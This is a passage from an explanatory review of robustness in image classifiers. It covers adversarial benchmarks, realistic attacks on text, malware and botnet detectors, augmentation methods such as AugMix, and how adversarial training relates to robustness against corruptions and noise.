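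These scores are current, though Bartoldson and colleagues published the leading CIFAR-10 network in 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026, and Bunzel found no leaderboard entry from after 2024. Better networks may exist outside the leaderboard. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, but Wu, Song and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves. For comparison, a well-known defence from 2018 scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary undefended network scores 0%.

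Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on clean inputs, but papers on defences often leave out the undefended network that would show the drop. Bunzel made the comparison and found that defended networks lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For about half of the networks in the review, no figure had been published for an undefended network of exactly the same design, so Bunzel used the figure for a similar design.

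A score of 100% is probably out of reach, at least on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated from this small study that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. If an attack has made a horse look like something else, a network that doesn't answer "horse" may be right, but the benchmark counts an error. People would score only about 90%, so part of the leading network's 26-point shortfall comes from a flaw in the test.

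### Realistic attacks outside image benchmarks

Almost any small change to a picture's pixel values gives another picture, but this isn't true of most other data. For example, a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) might receive the number of connections, the total bytes sent and the bytes per connection. The total must equal the product of the other two, but PGD treats all three as independent, so it can easily produce a combination that no real traffic could have.

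A realistic attack must produce something the attacker could send, such as a program that still runs and does its damage. The change should also look plausible to a person and survive any processing before the classifier, such as spelling correction. Attacks that meet these conditions are slow. In one study, altering a Windows malware file and checking that it still worked took 45 seconds on average, while PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter the numbers that describe the file.

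*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training a model on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, protects it against realistic ones. For text, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy", while the unrealistic attack changed letters, producing "pKorly". For botnet traffic, the realistic attack kept related quantities consistent, and for malware it altered working files. The table gives robust accuracy under the realistic attack.

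| Task | No protection | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic adversarial examples gave full protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Adding more of these examples didn't help, even when Dyrmishi and colleagues used four times as many for text and malware.

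They explain the differences by comparing how the attacks changed the data. For botnet traffic, both attacks pushed the data in nearly the same direction, and both relied most on the number of bytes sent from port 443. For malware, the directions differed much more, and the realistic attack moved the data about two thousand times further on the study's scale. The text attacks moved the data in similar directions and by similar amounts, but the realistic examples were more spread out, so the unrealistic ones covered only some of them.

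This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three tasks that also differed in other ways. The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so the researchers ran PGD on a separate neural network. This substitution can't fully explain the failure, because another unrealistic attack that didn't need gradients also failed. The perfect botnet scores cover only botnet traffic disguised as normal traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. The study's score for ordinary performance hardly changed, but it measures how well the detector ranks traffic and would not reveal a rise in false alarms at a fixed threshold.

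Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails under small pixel changes on image benchmarks will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, but that passing the small-change test doesn't imply robustness to those attacks. The malware result is consistent with the second claim.

### Robust accuracy compared with a failure rate

Robust accuracy is measured on photographs drawn at random, but the attack picks the change to each one. In a failure-rate test, chance would determine both, so a robust accuracy of 73.71% doesn't mean that the network will misread 26% of its images in use. RobustBench has a separate CIFAR-10 leaderboard for simulated corruptions such as noise and blur, where the best networks score 92.78%. This score isn't a failure rate either, because it gives every corruption equal weight.

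A particular attacker's success rate can be higher or lower than 26%. Someone who can choose the photograph as well as the change needs only one vulnerable image. Someone who can't inspect the network, or has to print the altered image and hold it in front of a camera, may succeed much less often.

More random tests make a failure rate more precise, but robust accuracy is also uncertain because the attack may have been too weak. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error from the choice of photographs is about 0.9 percentage points either way, and a larger test set would reduce it. No statistical margin accounts for a weak attack, and better attacks on the same images can only lower the robust accuracy.

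If the sign reader processes a million images a day with a failure rate of 1.43%, it should misread about 14,300 of them. Its robust accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate how many images it would misread because of attacks. That number also depends on how often attackers appear, which images they choose and whether they keep to the permitted changes.

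## Does training on disturbed or transformed samples improve robustness to corner cases?

Training a network on disturbed images usually makes it more accurate under the same disturbances, and often under similar ones. The gain shrinks, sometimes to almost nothing, when the test disturbance is unlike anything in training. Rare content is a separate problem, because blurring or rotating a picture of an empty street does not add a ball to it.

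### Training on altered copies

Suppose the sign reader does badly in fog, but its developers have only photographs from clear days. With *data augmentation*, they can make foggy training images themselves:

1. Draw a labelled photograph from the training set, such as a 30 sign.
2. Draw a disturbance and its strength at random, such as fog of medium density.
3. Apply the disturbance to a copy of the photograph.
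4. Keep the label "30" for the copy.
5. Train the network on both the original and the copy.

The program normally makes a new altered copy each time training returns to the photograph, so over many rounds the network trains on images of the same sign with thin fog, thick fog and the other listed changes.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, write the aim of training for corruption robustness as a formula. Training should adjust the network's internal numbers to make

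E[*L*(*f*(*h*(*x*)), *y*)]

as small as possible. Here *x* is a photograph from the training distribution, *y* is its label, *h* is a disturbance from a stated distribution, and *f*(*h*(*x*)) is the network's output for the disturbed photograph. *L* is the loss, and E means the average over photographs and disturbances. "No disturbance" can be one of the options for *h*, which takes care of the originals.

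A low average loss limits the failure rate because every error adds at least a fixed amount to the total loss. The usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the network's confidence in the correct label, from 0 to 1. When the network outputs a wrong label, it has at least as much confidence in that label as in the correct one, so *p* is at most ½ and the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A network with an average loss of 0.05 can therefore misclassify at most 0.05/0.69, or about 7%, of the images.

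This limit applies only to the mix of disturbances and the photographs in the average. If the developers drew fog half the time and never drew rain, a low loss puts no limit on errors in rain. The developers also still need to test on disturbed photographs that they kept out of training, because the limit doesn't cover them. The method works well within its range. In the noise experiments by Siedel and colleagues, for example, training on noise raised robust accuracy under noise on CIFAR-10 from 59% to 88%.

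### When the label stops being true

Step 4 assumes that the disturbance doesn't change the right answer. Many training programs mirror photographs left to right at random, which is harmless for cats and ships. But mirroring a "turn left" sign produces a "turn right" sign that is still labeled "left". If there are equally many signs of each kind and the program mirrors half of each, then half the right-pointing arrows in training are labeled "left", and the network can do no better than guess between the two labels.

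Whether a change is safe can also depend on its strength. A "straight ahead" arrow keeps its meaning when turned by 10 degrees, but points left or right when turned by 90. Swapping colours may also change an image's class, as with a bird pictured in *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019). Developers therefore have to check each operation against each class. Sometimes they can correct the label instead of dropping the operation, for example by relabelling mirrored left arrows as "right".

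### AugMix step by step

A single operation per image gives little variety, while a long chain of operations soon produces a picture that nobody could recognise. AugMix gets round this by running several short chains side by side and blending the results. The operations are simple ones, such as rotating the image, shifting it, or *posterising* it, which reduces the number of brightness levels. For each training photograph *x*, the program does the following:

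1. Build three chains. For each chain, draw one, two or three operations at random, with random strengths, and apply them to *x* one after another. Call the resulting images *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and use them to average the three images: *a* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃.
3. Draw another random weight *m* between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original: *x*₁ = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*a*.
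4. Repeat the first three steps with new random draws to get a second version, *x*₂.
5. Run the network on *x*, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and calculate the loss from all three outputs.

The weights in step 2 come from a Dirichlet distribution, and *m* comes from a Beta distribution. By default, every permitted combination is equally likely.

For example, a pixel might be 0.6 in the original image and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after the three chains. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.66. If *m* is 0.4, the blended value is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.66, or about 0.64. Two of the chains changed the pixel by 0.3, but the blended value differs from the original by only about 0.04.

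The loss has two parts:

*L*(*p*₀, *y*) + *λ* · JS(*p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂)

Here *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the lists of confidences that the network gives for *x*, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The first part is the ordinary loss on the original photograph. The second part, with a weight of *λ*, is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much the three lists disagree. To calculate it, take the average of the three lists, *M* = (*p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂)/3, and then

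JS = ⅓[KL(*p*₀‖*M*) + KL(*p*₁‖*M*) + KL(*p*₂‖*M*)],

where KL(*p*‖*M*) is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*M*) over all the labels.

Suppose the only possible labels are "30" and "80". The network gives "30" a confidence of 0.9 for the original, 0.9 for the first version and 0.3 for the second. The average confidence is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.34, and their mean, the divergence, is about 0.19. If the network had given 0.9 all three times, the divergence would have been zero. Training can lower this part of the loss only by making the outputs more alike.

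AugMix uses the true label only in the first part, so it never directly trains the network to classify the altered versions as a 30 sign. It still depends on the operations preserving the sign's meaning. If mirroring were one of them, the second part would push the network towards giving left and right arrows the same answer.

### What AugMix achieved, and what came later

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply 15 of the ImageNet-C corruption types to the CIFAR test images at five strengths. To keep these corruptions out of training, they used no noise or blur and removed operations such as contrast and brightness changes. They also tested parts of the method separately on one network, whose error rates are in the table.

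| Training method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| One random chain, with the consistency term | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Blended chains, with the consistency term (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

AugMix's random chains alone account for nearly two-thirds of its improvement on CIFAR-10-C. More mixing doesn't always help. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with *Mixup*, which blends two different training images, the error rate rose to 13.3%.

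On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, networks trained with AugMix had an average error of 5.1% across four network designs, compared with 5.4% for standard training. Their confidence was also more reliable. A well-calibrated network is right on about 70% of the images for which it reports 70% confidence. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points. This would help a car that slows down whenever its sign reader reports low confidence.

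On ImageNet-C, researchers often report the *mean corruption error*, a scale on which 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, a network from 2012. AugMix lowered the score of a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, from 80.6 to 68.4. These were the best results of their kind in 2019. Yang and colleagues compared several later training methods on the same design in 2026:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
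|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| TrivialAugment (2021) | 76.7% | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 |

The last two columns are mean corruption errors, so lower is better. The modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better training settings, and it does best on every measure. ConvNeXt-base, a newer and larger network, reached 53.6 on ImageNet-C with a similar recipe, which suggests the choice of network can matter more than the choice of augmentation.

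AugMix gains only 3.9 points on ImageNet-C in Yang and colleagues' comparison, which used standard training recipes, against 12.2 in the original experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix for 180 passes through the data and apparently gave the standard network fewer, so some of the original gain may have come from longer training. The two studies may also differ in other ways, but anyone choosing a method should probably expect the smaller gain until they have tried it on their own data.

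Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2025), in *A Validation Strategy for Deep Learning Models*, choose disturbances according to the network's weaknesses. They first find fragile training images by making many copies of each image with small random changes and scoring how often, and how confidently, the network gets the copies wrong. They then apply 15 common corruptions and six attacks to the most fragile images to see which cause the most errors. Finally, they add the worst corruption from each group, such as weather or blur, to AugMix's operations and retrain the network with these and with examples from one of the attacks.

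Nuhu and colleagues report that this method improves on existing ones. It suits a team that knows which conditions its system will meet, because it focuses training on the conditions that cause errors. But the added corruptions come from the standard benchmarks, so a better score on those benchmarks is no longer evidence of robustness to unfamiliar disturbances.

### Retraining on generated corner cases

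Developers can also search for images that make a network fail and add them to the training data. Gao and Han (2019) did this for traffic signs in *Automated Testing for Deep Learning Systems with Differential Behavior Criteria* and reported that accuracy increased by 259.2%, 53.6% and 58.3% for three networks. These are relative gains on a special set of images, so they do not by themselves show that retraining greatly improved the networks' ability to read signs.

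Gao and Han trained three small networks on 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs. The networks classified 88.6%, 90.7% and 91.8% of the 12,630 ordinary test images correctly. Gao and Han then used the DeepXplore method to cover parts of 1,000 of these test images with a rectangle or with black or white dots until the networks' predictions differed. They gave the altered images their original labels, added them to the training data and retrained the networks. The table gives accuracy on the altered images.

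| Network | Before retraining | After retraining | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 23.8% | 85.5% | 61.7 | 259.2% |
| LeNet-4 | 58.6% | 90.0% | 31.4 | 53.6% |
| LeNet-5 | 57.1% | 90.4% | 33.3 | 58.3% |

The "before" accuracies are low partly because the set includes only images on which the three networks disagreed. At least one network was therefore wrong on every image, so their average accuracy could not have exceeded 67%, however good they were on ordinary signs. The network with the lowest initial accuracy had the largest relative gain, and all three ended up close to 90%.

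A more serious problem with the "after" figures is that Gao and Han appear to have tested the retrained networks on the same images they had just added to the training data, since they describe no separate set. A network can do well on such images by memorising them. The seeds also came from the ordinary test set, so those 1,000 photographs were no longer a clean test of the retrained networks. The results do not show how retraining affected accuracy on ordinary signs.

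For comparison, Gao and Han also retrained the networks with the same number of unaltered test images, and separately with randomly transformed training images. Accuracy on the covered signs rose only slightly in both cases, which rules out the possibility that any extra data would have worked as well. The comparisons don't rule out memorisation, because neither comparison group had trained on the images used for scoring.

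It is also unclear whether the covered signs count as corner cases. A branch can hide part of a sign in ordinary use, but the program used the networks' gradients to place the rectangles where they would make the networks disagree. Gao and Han compare the images to stickers that an attacker might put on a stop sign. Training on these images may help a network handle rectangles placed this way more than it helps with branches.

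A better experiment would train on images generated from one group of signs and test on covered versions of other signs, with some of the covers placed at random. It would also report accuracy on ordinary signs and on photographs of signs behind real branches. The current study shows that three small networks can learn the generated images, but little else about corner cases.

*AI robustness analysis with consideration of corner cases* (2021) seems to point the other way, since it reports that removing likely corner cases from the training data improved robustness "to some extent". The researchers scored images of handwritten digits and industrial inspections with a version of surprise adequacy, dropped those with high scores and retrained the networks on the rest. They measured robustness by the *robustness radius*, which is roughly how far an input can change before the network's answer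 changes. Removing confusing images could well widen this margin around easy images while making the network worse at the confusing ones, so the result is not a reason to discard difficult images.

### Disturbances that were not in training

No developer will list every disturbance that can occur on a road, so it matters whether training on some of them helps with the rest. Early results were discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch on one kind of distortion at a time and compared them with people in a laboratory. Both sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

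Each network was much better than people on the distortion it had trained on. On most other distortions, the training helped slightly or made performance worse. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much the same to a person as uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Even so, a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

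Training on more distortions didn't make networks robust to an unseen one. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. The networks became accurate on all eight, but they classified only 11% to 14% of images correctly under the missing noise. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, so the images still contained enough information to classify them.

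AugMix seems to contradict this, since it halved the error rate on corruptions that Hendrycks and colleagues had carefully excluded. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, offer the explanation that an operation can resemble a test corruption even if it has a different name. AugMix doesn't use blur, for example, but overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something very like motion blur. In one of their experiments, training with shifts, rotations and similar operations improved accuracy under motion blur, while training with colour changes did not.

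To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues compare how transformations affect a network's last hidden layer. For each transformation, they record the average change in the layer's activations over 100 images. This gives a list of numbers, written *g*. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is then

*d* = min ‖*g*(*a*) − *ḡ*(*c*)‖,

where *ḡ*(*c*) is the average for the corruption and the minimum is over 100,000 random samples *a* from the training method. Only the closest sample counts.

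They chose the closest sample rather than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which is much like salt-and-pepper noise, its error under impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. Developers can therefore include many kinds of disturbance, each in a small share of the training images, without losing much accuracy on any of them.

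Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, combinations closer to the corruption clearly tended to give lower error. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between photographs that their measure of closeness represents it poorly.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in the usual benchmark. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ to test this. They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, and adjusted their strengths so that a network with standard training would make about as many errors on both sets. The table gives plain error rates, not errors relative to AlexNet.

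| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

*Patch Gaussian* adds noise to square patches of the training images. It matched AugMix on ImageNet-C, but on a new set of corruptions it was hardly better than standard training. AugMix, which uses a wider variety of operations, kept more than half of its gain. Five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources showed no consistent drop, so the new set wasn't simply harder.

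The improvement varies widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. The strongest combination in the table cut the error by 31 points under one regular noise pattern but by only about two under "inverse sparkles". The results also depend on which corruptions are in the set. If Mintun and colleagues had left out two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored about the same as standard training.

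In the 2026 comparison by Yang and colleagues, the ranking of methods also depended on the test set. TrivialAugment did better than Mixup on ImageNet-C but worse on ImageNet-C̄. However, AugMix's gain rose from 3.9 points on ImageNet-C to 4.6 on ImageNet-C̄, so the drop that Mintun and colleagues found may depend on how the networks were trained.

The failure that Geirhos and colleagues found shows that two kinds of noise can look alike to a person and still affect a network quite differently, so developers can't judge resemblance by eye. Training on computer-generated fog might therefore fail to help in real fog, even if the images look convincing.

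### From simulated to real weather

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence on how far improvements under simulated disturbances carry over to real weather, although their method isn't data augmentation. It keeps the parts of a network's first layers that change least under corruption, adds variants of them early in training and then trains as usual. They applied it to six networks that mark out objects in street scenes. On images with simulated corruptions, all six improved by 3.0 to 6.3 points on a measure of overlap between the marked and true areas.

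They also tested the six networks on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. One gained 3.8 points and another 1.6, two gained 0.1, and two got slightly worse. The network that gained most under simulated corruptions was one of the two that got worse. A different training method might improve performance more in real conditions, but these results are a good reason to test in real fog before claiming that a car can cope with it.

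### Networks that have seen the web

Networks trained on billions of web images have, in effect, already had some augmentation. Li and colleagues took a large network trained on about two billion web images and tested it on the six unfamiliar distortions in LAION-C. They then trained it further on other images with the same distortions and tested it again.

| Distortion | Before further training | After further training |
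|---|---|---|
| Stickers: patches of other pictures cover the object | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace each tile | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines: bent strokes redraw the picture | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover the object | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitch: strips and colours shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard: squares alternate between light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

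The same network classified 99.8% of undistorted images correctly, so even a very large and varied training set left large gaps in robustness. As in 2018, training on the exact distortion closed much of the gap. Li and colleagues ran this experiment only to show that the distorted images could be classified. They advise against training on LAION-C in general because it would then no longer test how models handle unfamiliar distortions.

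More encouragingly, the best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, who classified 11,400 distorted images in all, on most of the distortions. People still did better than every network on the strongest version of the vertical-line distortion. In the 2018 experiments, people had done better than networks on nearly every distortion that the networks had not trained on. The new distortions rarely occur on the web, so familiarity with them cannot explain all of the progress since then.

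The best networks seem to work differently from people, since they often make mistakes on different images. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks use the background as well as the object. The background can help when patches cover most of a boat but leave the water visible. It would help less with reading signs, because the street behind a sign seldom shows the exact number on it. The networks in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

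### Scenes that no disturbance can create

All of these tests use familiar objects under unfamiliar distortions. In the formula for augmentation, *h* changes the photograph, but *x* still comes from the training distribution. If 50,000 street photographs contain no ball, ten altered copies of each add 500,000 images without a ball. Once developers have a photograph of a ball in the road, they can add fog to it or make it darker, but every copy shows the same ball on the same street. To get more scenes, they have to collect, simulate or generate them.

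*Collecting* gives the most realistic images, but it is slow and expensive. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, studied the problem with the carmaker Hyundai. Their networks assign every pixel of a road image to a class such as "vehicle" or "lane", so people have to label the training images by hand. At Google's public prices, with three workers per image, labelling one second of video would cost roughly $300 to $600. Labelling every frame of an hour of video would cost one to two million dollars, so in practice people would label only some of the frames.

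Surprise adequacy can help people decide which frames to label. The original version is too slow for a carmaker's data, so Kim and colleagues used a faster one, which measures how far a pixel's activations lie from the average for its class, allowing for how much that class normally varies. The network tends to handle unsurprising frames well, so people can skip labelling them or label them later. In the Hyundai study, this cut labelling costs by up to half with a negligible loss of accuracy in evaluating the network.

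The method can only choose among scenes that a camera has recorded. Kim and colleagues left one of Hyundai's classes, the road marking at toll gates, out of their analysis because it appeared in only 32 of the 2,186 images in the first test set. Children running after balls are rarer than toll gates. A camera recording 24 frames a second would capture 48 frames of a ball that crosses the road in two seconds, but they would all show the same event.

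*Simulating* lets developers place a ball in front of a virtual car as often as they like, at dusk or in the rain, without endangering anyone. The simulator can label the ball's pixels automatically, so labelling costs almost nothing. But the images tend to look artificial, and a network may learn to recognise simulated balls but not real ones.

Gao and Han tried to make simulator pictures look more real with *CycleGAN*, which learns from two unmatched collections of images. One part of the program restyles a simulated street as a photograph, and another turns the result back. Training penalises differences between the original picture and the restored one, so the program tends to preserve the scene. In their examples, it replaced the sky and adjusted the light on the road. They give no accuracy figures for networks trained on such pictures, so we can't tell from the examples whether the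 technique helps a car to react to a real ball.

Using a generative model to produce whole scenes avoids the work of building a virtual street, but a model trained on few pictures of balls in the road may draw them badly or in unlikely places. Someone also has to check the labels, as with generated test images, because the model may have changed what the picture shows. Restyled simulator pictures need the same check. If the restyling program smooths away a small ball but the label still marks its position, the network learns to detect a ball on empty asphalt.

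For rare events that developers can name, simulation is probably the cheapest way to get many examples, provided they test the result on real photographs of similar events. Collecting real examples can also reveal events nobody has thought of.

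## Does protection against one kind of input carry over to the other?

Training a network to resist attacks usually also makes it more stable under small random noise, but often makes it less accurate in fog or at low contrast. Training a network on disturbances normally leaves it about as easy to attack as before. A broad comparison from 2019 found no link in either direction, but its data show why an average can hide one.

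### Training against the worst permitted change

In *adversarial training*, the program attacks the network while it is learning and trains it on the results:

1. Take a labelled photograph and search for the permitted change that most increases the network's loss, for example with PGD.
2. Add this change to the photograph and keep the correct label.
3. Adjust the network's weights, the internal numbers it learns, to reduce the loss on the altered photograph.
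4. Go on to the next photographs, attacking the updated network each time.

As a formula, training looks for the weights *θ* that give

min over *θ* of E[ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ],

where *δ* is the change to the photograph *x*, *ε* is the limit on its size, and E is the average over the training photographs. The program can only use the worst change its search finds, so a weak search may teach the network to resist only weak attacks.

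Augmentation with random noise replaces this maximum with an average over random changes. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely changes to a photograph of a 30 sign. The loss is 0.01 for 999 of them and 5 for the last one, which makes the network read the sign as 80. The average loss is only 0.015, so training with random noise gives only a weak signal for correcting the error. Adversarial training uses the maximum loss of 5, so it targets the error directly if the search finds that change.

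If the worst loss within the limit is low, the average loss under any random noise that stays within the limit is also low, because an average can't exceed the maximum. But a low average loss does not guarantee a low worst loss, as the example shows. This is one reason to expect protection against attacks to carry over to noise, but not the other way around.

The argument holds only for changes within the limit *ε*, and most disturbances are far larger. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that the usual simulated disturbances move a CIFAR-10 image about ten times as far as the limit they used in training. The effect of adversarial training on disturbances of that size can only be determined by experiment.

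### The 2019 experiment

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained networks to resist one kind of input or the other and tested each network on both. They grouped ImageNet photographs into five broad classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish) with 10,000 images each. Their main network was a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard design, which classified 83% of unaltered images correctly. They reached the same conclusions with a larger ResNet-50.

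They started with 17 disturbances that affect cameras in industrial use and reduced them to ten. They dropped JPEG compression and the rounding of pixel values because these hardly affected an ordinary network. They also kept only one of three kinds of noise and one of four kinds of blur, because within each group, training on any one kind protected well against the others. Geirhos and colleagues had found no such protection between two kinds of noise, but the noise here was milder, since the ordinary network kept about four-fifths of its accuracy.

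Laugros and colleagues defined a network's robustness score as its accuracy on disturbed images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The ordinary network scored 0.81 on images with Gaussian noise, which means it classified about 67% of them correctly. Training on all ten disturbances raised the mean score from 0.85 to 0.97. The largest reported gain was for colour changes, from 0.72 to 0.96.

To test performance on unfamiliar disturbances, the researchers trained ten more networks, each on nine of the ten disturbances, and tested each network on the one left out. These networks did slightly better than the ordinary one. For example, the network trained without noise scored 0.83 in noise, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary network and 0.96 for the network trained on all ten disturbances.

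For the attacks, they drew the limit at random between about 1 and 13 of the 255 brightness steps. The table shows scores for white-box attacks.

| Training | Mean over ten disturbances | One-step attack (FGSM) | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| All ten disturbances | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| FGSM examples | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| PGD examples | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Training on disturbances gave practically no protection against these attacks and didn't help against weaker ones. When Laugros and colleagues weakened the one-step attack by computing the altered images on a different network, the ordinary network scored 0.68 and the network trained on disturbances scored 0.67. Adversarial training did not change the mean score on disturbances. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

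### Opposite changes behind a stable average

The scores for individual disturbances don't support that conclusion. This is what training on PGD examples did to each of them:

| Disturbance | Ordinary training | PGD training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | +0.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| Upside-down flip | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
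| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Brightness change | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
| Shift | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.12 |

Adversarial training greatly improved the scores for noise and blur and lowered the score for contrast almost as much. The other three kinds of adversarial training that Laugros and colleagues tried gave much the same pattern. If the two kinds of robustness were independent, each score should have stayed roughly unchanged. The gains and losses happen to cancel out in this set of ten scores.

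The mean depends on what is in the set. Laugros and colleagues dropped some kinds of noise and blur. If those respond to adversarial training like the ones they kept, including all three kinds of noise and all four kinds of blur would have raised the mean from 0.83 to 0.88, and adversarial training would have looked helpful. They had a good reason to drop near-duplicates, which would have given noise and blur too much weight. But equal weights are also arbitrary, because a system that reads signs encounters low contrast far more often than upside-down signs.

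The score also does not reflect any fall in clean accuracy. If adversarial training lowered a network's clean accuracy from 83% to 75%, its score could stay at 0.85 even though its accuracy on disturbed images fell from 71% to 64%.

### Small random noise

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks of ten designs on seven image datasets. It found that adversarial training usually improved both adversarial robustness and probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a prediction stays correct under random change. Training aimed at probabilistic robustness did not improve both in the same way.

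The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training and noise training both used perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness under uniform noise up to the stated limit.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
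| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| PGD examples | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The adversarially trained network performed best on noisy inputs at both noise strengths, even though the other network had trained on that type of noise. Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training therefore improves probabilistic robustness "for free". They suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it.

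Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points (second column). Probabilistic robustness doesn't reflect this loss, because here it covers only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying clean accuracy by probabilistic robustness estimates the share of all test images that each network gets right in noise. For noise up to 0.03, this is about 93% after noise training and 84% after adversarial training. Adversarial training does better only in stronger noise, with 80% against 66% at 0.12.

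Even that advantage depends on the noise used for training. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network on Gaussian noise, kept within the same limit. This network had a clean accuracy of 93.32% and a probabilistic robustness of 85.32% under uniform noise up to 0.12, which is again about 80% of all images. By the same calculation, it did better than the adversarially trained network at lower noise strengths. An engineer who expects only sensor noise may therefore get more correct answers by training with noise. Training is also faster, since one pass through the training data took 3 seconds with noise and 30 with PGD.

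Adversarial training can also make results on the training images overstate robustness on new ones. Under PGD attack, the adversarially trained network was 25 points less accurate on test images than on training images. In light noise, its probabilistic robustness was 11.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 4.8 points lower after uniform-noise training.

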